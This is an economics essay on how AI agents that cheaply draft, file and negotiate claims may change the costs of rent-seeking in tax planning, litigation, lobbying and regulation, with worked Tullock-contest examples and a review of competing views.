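# AI agents and the cost of rent-seeking: tax planning, litigation, lobbying and regulatory gaming

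## What rent-seeking is, and which of its costs AI agents reduce

Rent-seeking is spending resources to obtain or keep a rent, which is a gain that comes from a favourable rule, ruling or privilege rather than from producing something of value. Economists first applied the idea to tariffs, monopolies and import licences, but it also covers much of what tax advisers, litigators and lobbyists do. Language models now do much of the written part of that work at very little cost. AI agents, which are programs built on such models that can also use a browser, an inbox or a phone line, have begun to do some of the rest.

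Suppose a government issues a single licence to import a good, and the licence is worth $1 million in profit to whoever holds it. Two firms want it, and each spends $300,000 on lawyers, consultants and trips to the ministry. Each has reason to spend, because otherwise its rival would get the licence. The winner ends up $700,000 ahead and the loser $300,000 behind, and the country imports exactly what it would have if the licence had been assigned at random. The $600,000 produced nothing, and the people who earned it could have spent their time on something useful. Economists use the term "rent dissipation" for the share of the prize that the contestants together spend trying to win it, which here is 60%.

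### How economists came to count the cost

For a long time economists left that $600,000 out. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers stop buying, and textbooks counted the value those customers lose (the "deadweight loss") as the cost of monopoly. Customers who keep buying pay more, but the monopolist gains what they lose, so the textbooks treated that money as a transfer. Measured this way, monopoly seemed to cost very little. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, reprints estimates from the time for the United States, which were 0.07% of national output in one study and 0.01% in another.

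Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, published in 1967 and reprinted in 2008, starts from the problem that those numbers are so small. Tullock argued that firms will spend money to win the transfer. If a firm can secure a $100 monopoly profit by spending $99 to force out its rivals, it will spend the $99. Its books then show a profit of $1, and a statistician who works from the books concludes that monopoly hardly matters. Similarly, stolen money only changes hands, but the thief's effort and the victim's locks use up resources. On this view, defenders' spending also counts as a cost, including whatever consumers spend to block a monopoly. Three journals rejected the article. Tullock recalls that two considered the argument wrong and one considered it already well known.

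Tullock had no name for the activity. Anne Krueger called it rent-seeking in her 1974 paper, *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, and described how people compete for rents even where nobody takes a bribe. If officials allocate import licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm can get more licences by building more plant, even while its existing plant stands idle. If they divide licences among all applicants, too many small importers go into business. If they decide case by case, firms try to influence them by travelling to the capital or hiring their relatives.

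In Krueger's model, people leave farming for the import trade until average earnings there, counting those who never get a licence, fall to the farm wage. The total value of the rents then equals the farm wage multiplied by the number of people seeking them. If moving these people back to farming would not lower what each farm worker produces, the lost food production is worth as much as the licences. Krueger put rents of all kinds at 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and rents from import licences alone at about 15% of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. These are rough estimates of the rents available, and they measure waste only if people competed for the full amount. Krueger conceded that the degree of competition is close to impossible to observe.

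Legal scholar Richard Posner's 1974 working paper *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, published in a journal in 1975, assumes that firms compete fully for a monopoly. They keep spending until the last dollar raises the expected value of the prize by just one dollar, and competition drives their expected profit to zero. The cost to society is then the deadweight loss plus the entire transfer. If a cartel raises the price of a good from $1 to $1.06 and sales fall from 100 units to about 94, the deadweight loss is half of 6 cents times 6 units, or 18 cents, and the transfer is 6 cents times 94 units, or $5.64. Counting the transfer as a cost makes the total about thirty times larger.

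Posner applied the method to regulated American industries and estimated a total cost of 5 to 10% of revenue for milk and about 20% for airlines. These estimates depend on the assumption that firms spend the full value of the prize trying to win it. They may spend less, as in the licence example, where the two firms spent 60%. How much they spend depends, among other things, on how strongly extra effort raises the chance of winning.

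### Lawful, and sometimes useful

Most of the activity this report covers is legal. Tax avoidance means arranging one's affairs within the law to owe less tax, while tax evasion means breaking the law to pay less. A shopkeeper might avoid tax by buying a van in December instead of January to claim the deduction a year sooner, or evade it by leaving cash sales out of the books. A developer can train an AI agent to refuse evasion, but that does nothing to limit avoidance.

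Regulatory gaming is meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. In the discovery stage of American litigation, for example, each side must give the other the documents that bear on the case. A party with something to hide can comply by handing over far too many documents, so that the opponent has to pay lawyers to find the ones that matter. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites an estimate from a defence lawyers' association that parties produce over a thousand pages in discovery for every page shown at trial.

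Compliance arbitrage is moving or relabelling an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it. A delivery company does this when it relabels its drivers as independent contractors to escape the rules on employees. The cost can go well beyond the adviser's fee, because people may change what they do to qualify for the lighter rule. Krueger's examples include apartment blocks that investors overbuilt because of how the tax code treated capital gains.

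Activities can't be sorted cleanly into productive work and rent-seeking, because some are both. In a lawsuit, for example, a judgment for damages moves money from one party to another, but it may also enforce a right, and the prospect of such judgments deters people from doing harm. In American debt collection, according to Curl and colleagues, more than 70% of defendants lose by default because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. New York offers defendants a tick-box form that asks, among other things, whether they wish to invoke "laches" (a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay). Help with that form costs little and would stop some people from paying money they do not owe, and it might also discourage collectors from filing bad claims.

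But the legal system also rewards effort meant only to hurt the other side. The side with higher costs tends to settle on worse terms, so each side has a reason to make the case expensive for the other. The useful question about any piece of legal or lobbying work is therefore whether extra effort makes the decision more accurate or only improves one side's chances. Some legal work has no opponent. Curl and colleagues give the example of estate planning, where lower costs simply make wills cheaper.

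### What agents can do at the end of 2026

Seeking an advantage takes roughly the same steps whether the target is a tariff or a refund. Somebody has to find an opening, draft the request, file it, follow it up, and often negotiate. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes how Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, went through most of these steps to get a refund on two shirts. He had given Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, access to his inbox and asked it to clear out old emails. Unprompted, Muse pointed out that a shop had cut the price of the shirts since he bought them. The shop refused his request to match the lower price. Muse then suggested wording for a one-time courtesy exception, and the shop refunded $54.11. Muse also made phone calls to cancel one of his subscriptions and negotiate down the price of another, saving him about $500 a year.

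The shop lost what Lindsey gained, so the refund was a transfer. He could have claimed it without AI, but said he would never have thought of it. Many claims go unmade because nobody notices them, and an agent that reads all of a person's mail finds many of them. This is probably the least appreciated of the changes. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) advertises the same service from Dots, the company's rival agents. In its example, a Dot sees that a television bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

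Drafting is the step with the best evidence outside shopping. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand on public services that officials or credible outside sources attributed to AI. In almost all of them, a language model wrote the text and a person did everything else by hand. They write that agents could in principle also scan for entitlements, work through government websites, attach documents, track deadlines and make follow-up calls. But they saw no sign yet of agents doing the more sophisticated parts, such as finding their own way around a website.

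That paper came out in August 2026, a month before Muse and Dots, so it could not have measured their effect, and agents can now do more of the filing. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse fills in forms and pays with the user's card. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Dots will also soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026), which would let a company or an agency reply directly to the agent. An agent that can sign in, fill in forms and receive email has most of what it needs to handle a routine claim from start to finish.

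How well agents negotiate is much less clear. The evidence is mostly Meta's own description and stories like Lindsey's, and the stories vary. In TechRadar's *Meta's chief AI officer says its Muse AI can save you $1,000*, the writer tested it and saved $35. Meta told NPR that shopping is the most common use of Muse, so none of this shows that many people are using consumer agents for tax appeals or small-claims cases. Still, the potential reach is large, since more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in its first month and a half, and the basic version is free.

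### What has not become cheap

An AI agent may generate a claim in a minute, but the adjudicator (the judge, official or agency that must decide it) may still need an hour to read it. Curl and colleagues expect judges who face a flood of AI-written filings either to take longer over cases or to pass more of the work to assistants, with worse decisions as a result. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many public services already run close to capacity, and that some governments knowingly tolerate tedious procedures because these hold demand down. Claimants don't pay for the adjudicator's reading time, so when writing becomes cheaper and reading does not, the public and the opposing side bear a larger share of the total cost.

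Clients also still have to spend their own time. An agent can draft a whole contract, but someone at the company has to understand what it commits the company to.

AI agents have not made personal access to officials cheap either. The importers Krueger described moved to the capital and gave jobs to retired officials, and a language model can't substitute for that. An agent can write a senator an excellent letter, but it can't replace a twenty-year acquaintance, which may well be worth more once every office receives a thousand such letters. Cheaper drafting also doesn't lower the cost of the idle factories that firms built to qualify for licences.

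Agents also raise questions of liability. Most American states forbid anyone but a lawyer to apply the law to a particular person's circumstances, and it is unclear how those rules treat AI tools. LegalZoom, which automates legal paperwork, has faced lawsuits on this ground for years and changed its business model to settle one of them. NPR reports that the bank Wells Fargo now tells customers who give an agent their login that they alone are responsible for whatever it does. Agents' makers also require human approval for important actions. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that users must approve each purchase a Dot makes, although OpenAI expects to let them delegate more over time. Some retailers and service providers ban agents from their platforms.

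### Faithful agents and a worse total

In economics, an agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most worry about AI agents concerns the gap between what the agent pursues and what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this gap to an incomplete contract, since a developer cannot specify in advance what the system should do in every situation and so cannot be certain what it is optimising. A principal-aligned agent reliably pursues what its principal wants, within whatever limits it has been given.

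Closing the gap between principal and agent helps the principal but may not help everybody else. Suppose a buyer and a seller stand to gain $50 between them from a deal. Each does better with an agent that is in no hurry to agree, so each tells its agent to hold out for at least $30. Both agents obey, and the deal falls through because $50 can't be split into two shares of $30. Hadfield and Koh see this danger with AI agents, because people can shape an AI agent's preferences far more freely than a human negotiator's. They also expect agents to make ordinary buying and selling more efficient by searching and comparing prices with almost no effort, so whether a faithful agent does good or harm may depend on the setting.

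If both firms in the licence example had an agent that did $300,000 worth of lawyers' and consultants' work for $3,000, they might keep the savings, and the waste would nearly vanish. Or each might order a hundred times as much work, because the other will, and the ministry would have to read it all. The question is which of these happens in tax, litigation, lobbying and regulation, and who gains and who loses when it does. Another question is what institutions and the makers of agents can do if the overall result is worse even though no agent has failed its principal or broken a law.

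## Three views of what cheaper advantage-seeking does to society

Writers give roughly three answers to the question of what cheaper advantage-seeking does to society. One is that people mostly do more of it, so everybody works harder for the same result. Another is that the high cost of asserting one's interests was unjust to begin with because it left out people without money, so lower costs are welcome even if some of the extra activity is wasteful. A third is that the result depends on the rules of each contest, which people can change. Few writers hold only one of these views, and they disagree mostly about what will happen if nobody intervenes.

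### More work for the same result

Curl and colleagues make the fullest case that effort escalates. They distinguish the inputs of legal work, such as lawyers' hours and software, from its outputs, documents such as briefs and contracts, and from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute or a closed deal. AI clearly reduces the input that each output needs. But the outcome of a dispute depends on how one side's work compares with the other's, so winning may cost just as much even when each document costs less.

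Suppose each side in a lawsuit pays $5,000 for a brief of about equal quality, and AI then cuts the price of a brief to $500. Either side could keep the saving or spend the full $5,000 on ten briefs, and if one side buys ten, the other has to do the same or fall behind. Once both have done so, each has spent the same money as before and has the same chance of winning, but the judge has twenty briefs to read instead of two. Curl and colleagues call this an upward shift in the competitive equilibrium, the level of effort at which neither side gains by doing more or less.

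The market for lawyers does little to stop this. Lawyers who bill by the hour earn more when a case grows. Clients can't easily tell when they have bought enough legal work, because the work is hard to judge even after the case is over and there is always another precedent to look up.

Curl and colleagues accept that the argument has limits. Courts cap the length of many filings, and some legal questions are only so complicated. AI could also make lawyers cheaper by doing work that doesn't provoke a response from the other side, such as finding clients and chasing invoices. According to a 2017 survey they cite, lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work and collected payment for 1.6, while such tasks took up much of the rest.

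Their main historical evidence is the discovery stage of litigation, whose designers expected lawyers to cooperate. But a party that receives a request has to search its own files for its opponent at its own expense, while hoping to find as little as possible. The opponent can drive up that party's costs by asking for far too much. The responding party can also make things difficult for its opponent, by handing over too many documents or in other ways. The legal scholar Charles Yablon described a case in which a party printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper, so that the opposing lawyers could barely read them and felt sick when they tried.

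When records became digital, software let lawyers search a given set of documents faster, but the number of documents also grew enormously. Curl and colleagues think this growth outweighed the faster searching and raised the cost of discovery. Where parties use discovery, it accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs. Average litigation costs among Fortune 200 companies rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.

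These last figures are weaker than they look. They come from Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010). The group wanted a federal committee to restrict discovery, and submitted the survey to it with two other business lobby groups. Fewer than one in five of the companies surveyed answered. Curl and colleagues attach the figures to cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, but in the survey they are average annual outside litigation costs per company, so they would also rise if people sued these companies more often. The groups also did not separate cases with electronic discovery from the rest. However, hourly rates hardly changed, which favours the escalation story because it suggests that companies were buying more legal work and not just paying more for it.

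The survey also appears to be the source of the estimate that parties produce a thousand pages for every page they show at trial. In major cases that reached trial in 2008, the average was 4,980,441 pages produced and 4,772 pages marked as exhibits. Any search for a few important pages will turn up many unimportant ones, so we can't tell from the ratio alone how much of the work was wasted.

Lawyers for Civil Justice acknowledged that a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, had different results. The lawyers in that survey thought that in most cases discovery was reasonable and unlikely to affect settlement. The business groups attributed the difference to the sample, which included many solo practitioners and civil rights cases. Both surveys could be right, in which case escalation mainly affects large cases between wealthy parties, and most lawsuits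 have too little at stake to trigger it. Alexandra Lahav, a legal scholar whom Curl and colleagues cite, has asked courts to start logging discovery requests because the existing evidence is inconclusive. The history shows at most that cheaper searching did not visibly make litigation cheaper for very large companies.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, sees the same pattern far beyond the courts. His Schneier on Security essay *Is AI Good for Democracy?* describes an arms race in which rivals make ever more use of a technology they all have, each trying to gain an edge over the others. In 2017, for instance, American broadband providers orchestrated millions of fraudulent public comments against regulation of their industry, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour of it. Any lead in such a race is likely to be temporary. Schneier's most distinctive claim is that AI companies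 profit whoever is ahead, because they sell to every side.

In the licence example, lawyers and consultants collected the $600,000 that the two firms wasted. On Schneier's account, AI companies will collect it instead. How much they can keep depends on competition between them. If several companies sell equally good agents, the price of an agent's work should fall towards the cost of running it. If one company's agent regularly beats the others, both firms need it, and the company can charge each of them a large part of the licence's value.

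### High cost as rationing

*AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, opens with Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that closed to submissions in 2023 because so many people were sending in AI-written stories. Like many institutions, it had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much it received. Schneier and Sanders don't want writing to become difficult again, because they argue that everybody should have the help with persuasive prose that rich people have long been able to pay for. They object to fraud, such as a lobbyist inventing thousands of letters from citizens, and to uses of AI that give more power to people who are already powerful.

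Michael Abramowicz's *Law's Cost Disease* gives an economic account of how law became so expensive. It draws on the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease". A Schubert quartet needs as many players today as when Schubert wrote it, while a worker in a television factory makes far more televisions than before, so concerts become expensive compared with televisions. Law may have the same problem. Between 2001 and 2023, the price of legal services for American consumers rose 22% more than prices in general, although Abramowicz warns that we can't tell from price statistics whether the services also improved.

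Litigants respond to high prices by settling or giving up. When a wronged person gives up, they go uncompensated and the law deters less harm. An economist who counts only what people spend on contests would miss these losses, because someone who gives up spends nothing on lawyers. Abramowicz notes that only a small share of workers who believe an employer discriminated against them ever pursue a claim, partly because of the cost.

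High costs also distort the settlements that people do reach. Suppose both sides agree a claim is worth $50,000 on its merits. Going to court would cost the plaintiff $30,000 but the defendant only $5,000, because it is a company that handles such cases all the time. The plaintiff would net $20,000 from a trial and so should accept anything above that, while the defendant should pay up to $55,000. If they split the difference, the plaintiff gets $37,500. If AI cut both sides' costs by nine-tenths, the range would narrow to between $47,000 and $50,500, with a midpoint of $48,750. The company's costs would still be a sixth of the plaintiff's, but the dollar gap would be too small to affect the settlement much.

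The same reasoning applies to defendants. A company may settle a worthless claim if fighting it would cost more. Abramowicz expects companies to do this less often when a defence is cheap, which would make worthless claims less attractive to file.

The main reply to the escalation argument is that while AI agents may cancel out each other's gains when both parties could already afford to fight, they help people who could not, even against opponents with the same tools. For example, a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's $2,000 deposit, and a lawyer would cost $3,000. The landlord knows the tenant won't sue, so the claim is worth nothing. If an agent can prepare the case for $50, the claim has an expected value of $950 after that cost, even if the landlord's own agent cuts the tenant's chance of winning from 70% to 50%.

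The reply works only if the case stays small. If the landlord's agent files so many motions that answering them costs the tenant $1,000, the tenant is no better off than before. The argument therefore applies better to small-claims courts, which keep procedure simple, than to patent litigation. Curl and colleagues cite a survey finding that a patent dispute worth less than $1 million typically costs the two sides $1 million.

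The stronger side can also get new technology first. Debt collection lawsuits in the United States grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, as technology allowed collectors to buy old debts and file claims cheaply. Abramowicz cites research by Daniel Wilf-Townsend on "assembly-line plaintiffs", companies that file huge numbers of small claims, some with weaknesses that no defendant spots. Much of the harm here came from making it cheap for plaintiffs to sue, and cheap legal help for defendants might repair some of it.

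A non-profit called Upsolve tried to provide that help by training volunteers to guide defendants through New York's tick-box form. It asked a federal court to protect it from the state's ban on unlicensed legal practice. A judge granted an injunction, but an appeals court overturned it in September 2025. Some of the high cost of law therefore comes from the profession's own rules, which AI doesn't remove.

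### Bargaining instead of fighting

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier hopes that agents could remove much of the reason to fight, rather than just make litigation cheaper. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could agree on a payment that left both better off. In practice, finding the right people, settling the terms and enforcing them is expensive. People therefore ask the government for a rule, and organised interests learn to exploit the process that produces it.

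Krier imagines an AI agent for every person that can strike thousands of small bargains a day based on that person's preferences. A delivery truck's agent would face a higher charge for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or choose another route. A developer who wants to put up an ugly building would have to offer residents enough money to agree, whereas today the developer needs influence with the planning authority.

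His best argument concerns large groups whose members each have little at stake. A factory that wants to pollute more has one owner with a lot to gain, while each of 10,000 neighbours loses too little to justify organising the others. Many rents survive for the same reason, because a few people collect them and many others each pay a little. If agents could instantly assemble the neighbours into a bargaining group, the factory would face a comparably strong opponent.

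Krier addresses the objection that poor people might have worse agents. He suggests that governments pay for basic ones, as they pay for public defenders, and expects the price to fall quickly in any case. He also concedes that a good agent doesn't make its principal rich, so a poor farmer may still sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the cash. He would keep equal votes for some community decisions.

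One stubborn homeowner might also demand a huge payment to let a building go ahead. Krier proposes that the homeowners' agents privately enter the lowest sum each would accept, and that the developer receive a single offer at a common price. He argues that a homeowner would then gain nothing by exaggerating and might lose the deal. That is true of most homeowners, but if everyone has to agree, the common price must be at least the highest sum entered, so whoever entered it gains by asking for more. Krier's other safeguard, a regular tax on whatever value an owner claims, looks stronger because owners who exaggerate would pay more tax.

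A harder problem is deciding who holds which rights at the start, because nobody can buy or sell quiet until the law settles whether people have a right to make noise or a right to silence. Krier leaves this to existing law and democratic politics. But once residents can sell the right to block a building, that right is worth money, and both residents and developers have a reason to lobby over who gets it. Easier bargaining would then move some of the rent-seeking to an earlier stage. It would also make it easier to threaten a nuisance and collect a payment for stopping.

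Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that some friction is useful, and it applies well beyond bargaining. An employer can infer that an applicant wants the job if the application takes a day to write, but not if it takes a second. Krier's argument also depends on agents reaching agreements, and they can fail to do so when each insists on a large share, like the buyer's and seller's agents that each held out for $30 of a $50 gain. The argument is about what much more capable agents could do, and no evidence from a real market supports it yet.

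### Contests have rules

Whether cheaper effort leads to escalation or to savings depends partly on what the person in charge rewards. In the licence example, each firm spends because the ministry might favour whoever presents the stronger case. A different rule would change the outcome even if the agents and the firms' motives stayed the same. If the ministry drew lots, extra work would not improve a firm's chances, and neither firm would pay for it. If it auctioned the licence, the firms would compete by bidding money that went to the treasury. If it read only ten pages from each applicant, AI would make those pages cheaper to produce and the firms could keep much of the savings.

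Curl and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They predict escalation by default, but they regard the features that make law expensive as choices about procedure and professional regulation. They even hope that alarm about AI will help, because people tend to accept reform more readily when a profession seems to be in crisis. Krier's view also depends on institutions, since a bargain between two agents is worth little without a court to enforce it.

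Leaving the rules alone is also a choice, because their effects change when the cost of enforcing them changes. Abramowicz notes that legislatures often set criminal penalties higher than they think necessary, so that prosecutors who lack time for trials can obtain guilty pleas by threatening long sentences. If AI gives prosecutors that time, defendants could serve sentences that were meant only as threats. Similarly, a copyright owner who now ignores minor infringements might pursue them all.

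Some legal rules already adjust automatically when costs fall. American judges must weigh the expense of discovery against the needs of the case, so if each document costs less to produce, they should allow more documents. Abramowicz calls such rules "automatic stabilizers" and welcomes them, because more evidence should lead to better decisions. Curl and colleagues discuss the same behaviour as a reason total costs may stay high. They differ from Abramowicz on how much the additional documents are worth.

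The weakness of relying on institutions is that interested parties also fight over changes to the rules. A law firm that profits from long cases can use agents to oppose a limit on their length, and ministry officials who enjoy being sought out by applicants may not want to choose among them by lottery. Agents can also increase the number of filings within weeks, while a change to court rules can take years.

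### Where the views part

Total spending is the price of work multiplied by the amount people buy, so it rises if the amount grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Abramowicz models this for lawsuits, where the two sides go to court if their estimates of what the case is worth differ by more than their combined legal costs. For example, a plaintiff might think a $100,000 claim has a 60% chance of succeeding, while the defendant thinks it has a 45% chance. If a trial would cost each side $10,000, the plaintiff would accept anything above $50,000 and the defendant would pay up to $55,000, so they settle. If it would cost each side $5,000, the plaintiff wants at least $55,000 and the defendant offers at most $50,000, so they go to court and spend $10,000 between them on a trial instead of nothing.

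In Abramowicz's simulations, halving costs multiplied the number of litigated cases by 2.3 under his baseline assumptions, so total spending would rise by 15%. Under other assumptions, the number of cases stayed the same, which would halve spending, or was multiplied by 3.4, which would raise spending by 70%. Abramowicz doesn't think anyone can yet say which assumptions are right. The model also takes the cost of each case as given, so it leaves out the growth of effort within a case, which is Curl and colleagues' main worry.

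Even a large increase in spending might be worthwhile if it led to better decisions, but that is very hard to judge from outside. Between 1996 and 2016, the typical merger or acquisition agreement grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages. The legal scholar John Coates considers the additional pages a sensible response to new legal risks. Others point out that German contracts seem to do the same job in fewer words, which suggests that American companies may be paying largely for protection against each other's lawyers. Experts disagree even about contracts that well-advised companies willingly pay for, so the value of extra spending on lawsuits or lobbying is unlikely to be easy to judge.

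Who gains probably depends on whom the cost was holding back. People like the tenant stand to gain most where the stakes are modest and the procedure is short. Where a case can grow without limit, the party with more at stake can keep adding to it. Krier and Schneier also disagree about the companies that supply the agents. Krier expects competition to lower prices and users to abandon any agent that serves them badly, while Schneier expects a few very large companies to take most of the money.

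Lawmakers may change the rules in response, but it isn't obvious how. Abramowicz thinks that cheap law would allow them to rely less on bright-line rules, such as a fixed speed limit, and more on standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. Standards fit individual cases better but give people more to argue about. Lawmakers might instead write longer, more detailed rules once complying with them is easy, although some people expect AI to eliminate the lobby for complex rules.

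All of this assumes that somebody can decide the cases as fast as they are filed. Curl and colleagues cite a rough forecast by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Abramowicz expects AI to make judges faster too, but he thinks they will want to check what it writes, which may leave a longer queue for trial. According to Schneier on Security, Brazil's courts adopted AI to sort their cases and then faced a growing number filed with AI's help. If decisions become slower or more careless, claimants who can now afford to file may still not get a fair hearing.

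The writers also disagree about whether an agent should ever hold back. Krier wants it to be a tireless advocate within the law and its provider's terms, and expects users to leave providers whose agents are anything less. If only one agent in an arms race holds back, its principal loses and total advantage-seeking falls only slightly. And if the principal is the tenant with the $2,000 deposit, restraint would restore the disadvantage the agent had removed. A limit that binds both sides avoids the first problem, but someone has to decide which claims to block, and a developer may be poorly placed to tell the tenant from the assembly-line plaintiff.

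## Whether total spending rises when effort gets cheaper

In the simplest economic model of a contest, making effort cheaper for everybody leaves total spending unchanged. The contestants buy more effort in proportion to the fall in its price, and their chances of winning stay the same. Whoever has to read the extra work is worse off. Spending can still rise, mostly because cheaper effort brings in people who used to stay out and lets weak contestants compete seriously. It can also fall if extra effort stops making much difference to who wins.

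### The basic contest

In a Tullock contest, a model Gordon Tullock set out in 1980, each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A firm that files 300 pages against a rival's 100 therefore has a 75% chance. Economists adjust this by raising each contestant's effort to a power, r, before working out the shares. The exponent measures decisiveness, or how strongly extra effort raises the chance of winning. When r is 2, the firm with 300 pages has a 90% chance, and when r is 0.5 it has a 63% chance.

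*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) recounts earlier proofs that only this formula meets three conditions. A contestant's own effort raises its chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances. The odds between two contestants don't depend on what a third one does. And if everybody multiplies their effort by the same number, nobody's chance changes.

Suppose n identical contestants compete for a prize worth V, and each unit of effort costs c. One of them buys x units while each of the others buys y. Its expected profit is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spends:

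V · xʳ / (xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ) − cx

It keeps buying until one more unit adds exactly c to its expected winnings. Taking the derivative with respect to x, that point is where

V · r xʳ⁻¹ (n − 1)yʳ / (xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ)² = c

Because the contestants are identical, they all end up choosing the same amount, so y equals x. The left side then shrinks to rV(n − 1)/(n²x), and solving for x gives each contestant's effort:

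x = rV(n − 1)/(n²c)

Multiplying by the price c and by the n contestants gives total spending:

rV(n − 1)/n

The price of effort has dropped out. (The derivation holds only if contestants expect at least to break even, which for two of them means that r is no higher than 2.)

If two firms compete for the import licence worth $1 million, r is 1 and effort is measured in pages, each firm spends $250,000 whatever a page costs. If the ministry spends $5 of an official's time reading each page, the totals are as follows.

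| Price of a page | Pages filed | Firms' total spending | Ministry's reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| $10 | 50,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| $1 | 500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |

The firms are in effect competing on how much they spend. If both spend $250,000, each buys as many pages as the other, whatever a page costs. A lower price gives both firms more pages but leaves their chances even, which is the upward shift that Curl and colleagues predict for lawsuits. The ministry's reading costs grow tenfold each time the price of a page falls to a tenth. Once a page costs the firms less than the $5 it costs the ministry to read, writing and reading together cost more than the licence is worth.

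The firms can lose too. Suppose each has to pay someone $5 a page to read the other's filings, as in a lawsuit. When the price of producing a page falls from $100 to $10, each firm's expected profit drops from $237,500 to $125,000. Both firms would have been better off without agents, even though the agents did exactly what the firms asked.

The result depends heavily on the condition that only the ratio of efforts matters. Suppose instead that the ministry already has a view of the two firms, and that this view counts for as much as 1,000 pages from each, so a few extra pages make little difference. At $100 a page each firm buys 1,500 pages for $150,000, while at $10 it buys 24,000 pages for $240,000, so total spending rises from $300,000 to $480,000. A licence worth $300,000 would attract no effort at $100 a page, but at $10 the two firms would together spend $130,000 on it. What an official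 already knows can limit spending when effort is expensive, but it counts for little against the many more pages that firms submit when effort is cheap.

### When one side has cheaper effort

New tools rarely reach everyone at once. If two contestants pay c₁ and c₂ for a unit of effort, and r is 1, each buys until one more unit is worth its price:

V · x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁ and V · x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

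Multiplying the first equation by x₁ and the second by x₂ makes the left sides equal, so the two contestants spend the same amount of money. The one with the lower cost gets more effort for that money. If c₁ is the lower cost, its chance of winning is c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Total spending is 2Vc₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)².

Suppose two firms each pay $100 a page, and then one gets an agent that writes pages for $10. That firm now has a 91% chance of winning. Its rival cuts most of its effort, and total spending falls from $500,000 to about $165,000. When the rival gets the same agent, total spending returns to $500,000. A researcher would therefore conclude that AI lowers total spending if the data covered only the first firm's adoption, and that AI raises it if the data covered only the second's.

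Equalising access therefore raises spending. It also raises the second firm's chance of winning from 9% to 50%, and its expected profit from about $8,000 to $250,000. If the prize is a tenant's deposit and the tenant is in the right, the extra spending may be well worth it, because total spending is low in the unequal case only because the tenant has stopped trying. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reviews laboratory studies in which, as predicted, weaker players reduce their effort against stronger ones. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

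If a firm's disadvantage is a smaller budget rather than a higher cost of effort, a price cut that both sides get doesn't improve its chance of winning once both are in the contest. Suppose one firm can spend only $20,000 and its rival does best by spending about $121,000. At $100 a page, the poorer firm files 200 pages against about 1,200 and has a 14% chance of winning. At $10 a page, it files 2,000 against about 12,000, and its chance is still 14%. An agent helps the poorer firm only if it supplies something the richer firm already had, such as competent drafting, or makes it possible for the poorer firm to enter at all.

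### Letting more people in

Most contests have a fixed cost of entry. A firm has to learn the procedure, hire someone who knows it, and put together a first application before any of its effort counts. If this cost is F and r stays at 1, each of n contestants can expect to win V/n and spends V(n − 1)/n² on effort, which leaves V/n². Contestants keep entering as long as that covers F, so about √(V/F) enter.

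Total spending is then V(n − 1)/n on effort plus nF on entry. If F equals V/n², the entry costs add up to V/n, and the total is exactly V. So when anyone who pays F can enter, the contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth, whatever the size of F. Posner's assumption of full competition for a monopoly implies the same result.

Contestants come in whole numbers, though, and that matters most when entry is expensive. If it costs $300,000 to apply for the $1 million licence, only one firm applies. A second would expect just $250,000 after paying for its effort, which is less than the cost of entering. The sole applicant gets the licence with a token application, and the total outlay is $300,000. If an agent cuts the entry cost to $40,000, five firms apply. They spend $800,000 on effort and $200,000 on entry, for a total of $1 million. Cutting the entry cost again to $10,000 brings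 in ten firms, and the total stays at $1 million. (In between, it can be somewhat lower. At $120,000 two firms enter and the total is $740,000.)

Cheaper entry raises total spending where the old cost kept rivals out, but has little effect where everyone with an interest was already competing. Either way, ten applications take the adjudicator longer to deal with than five.

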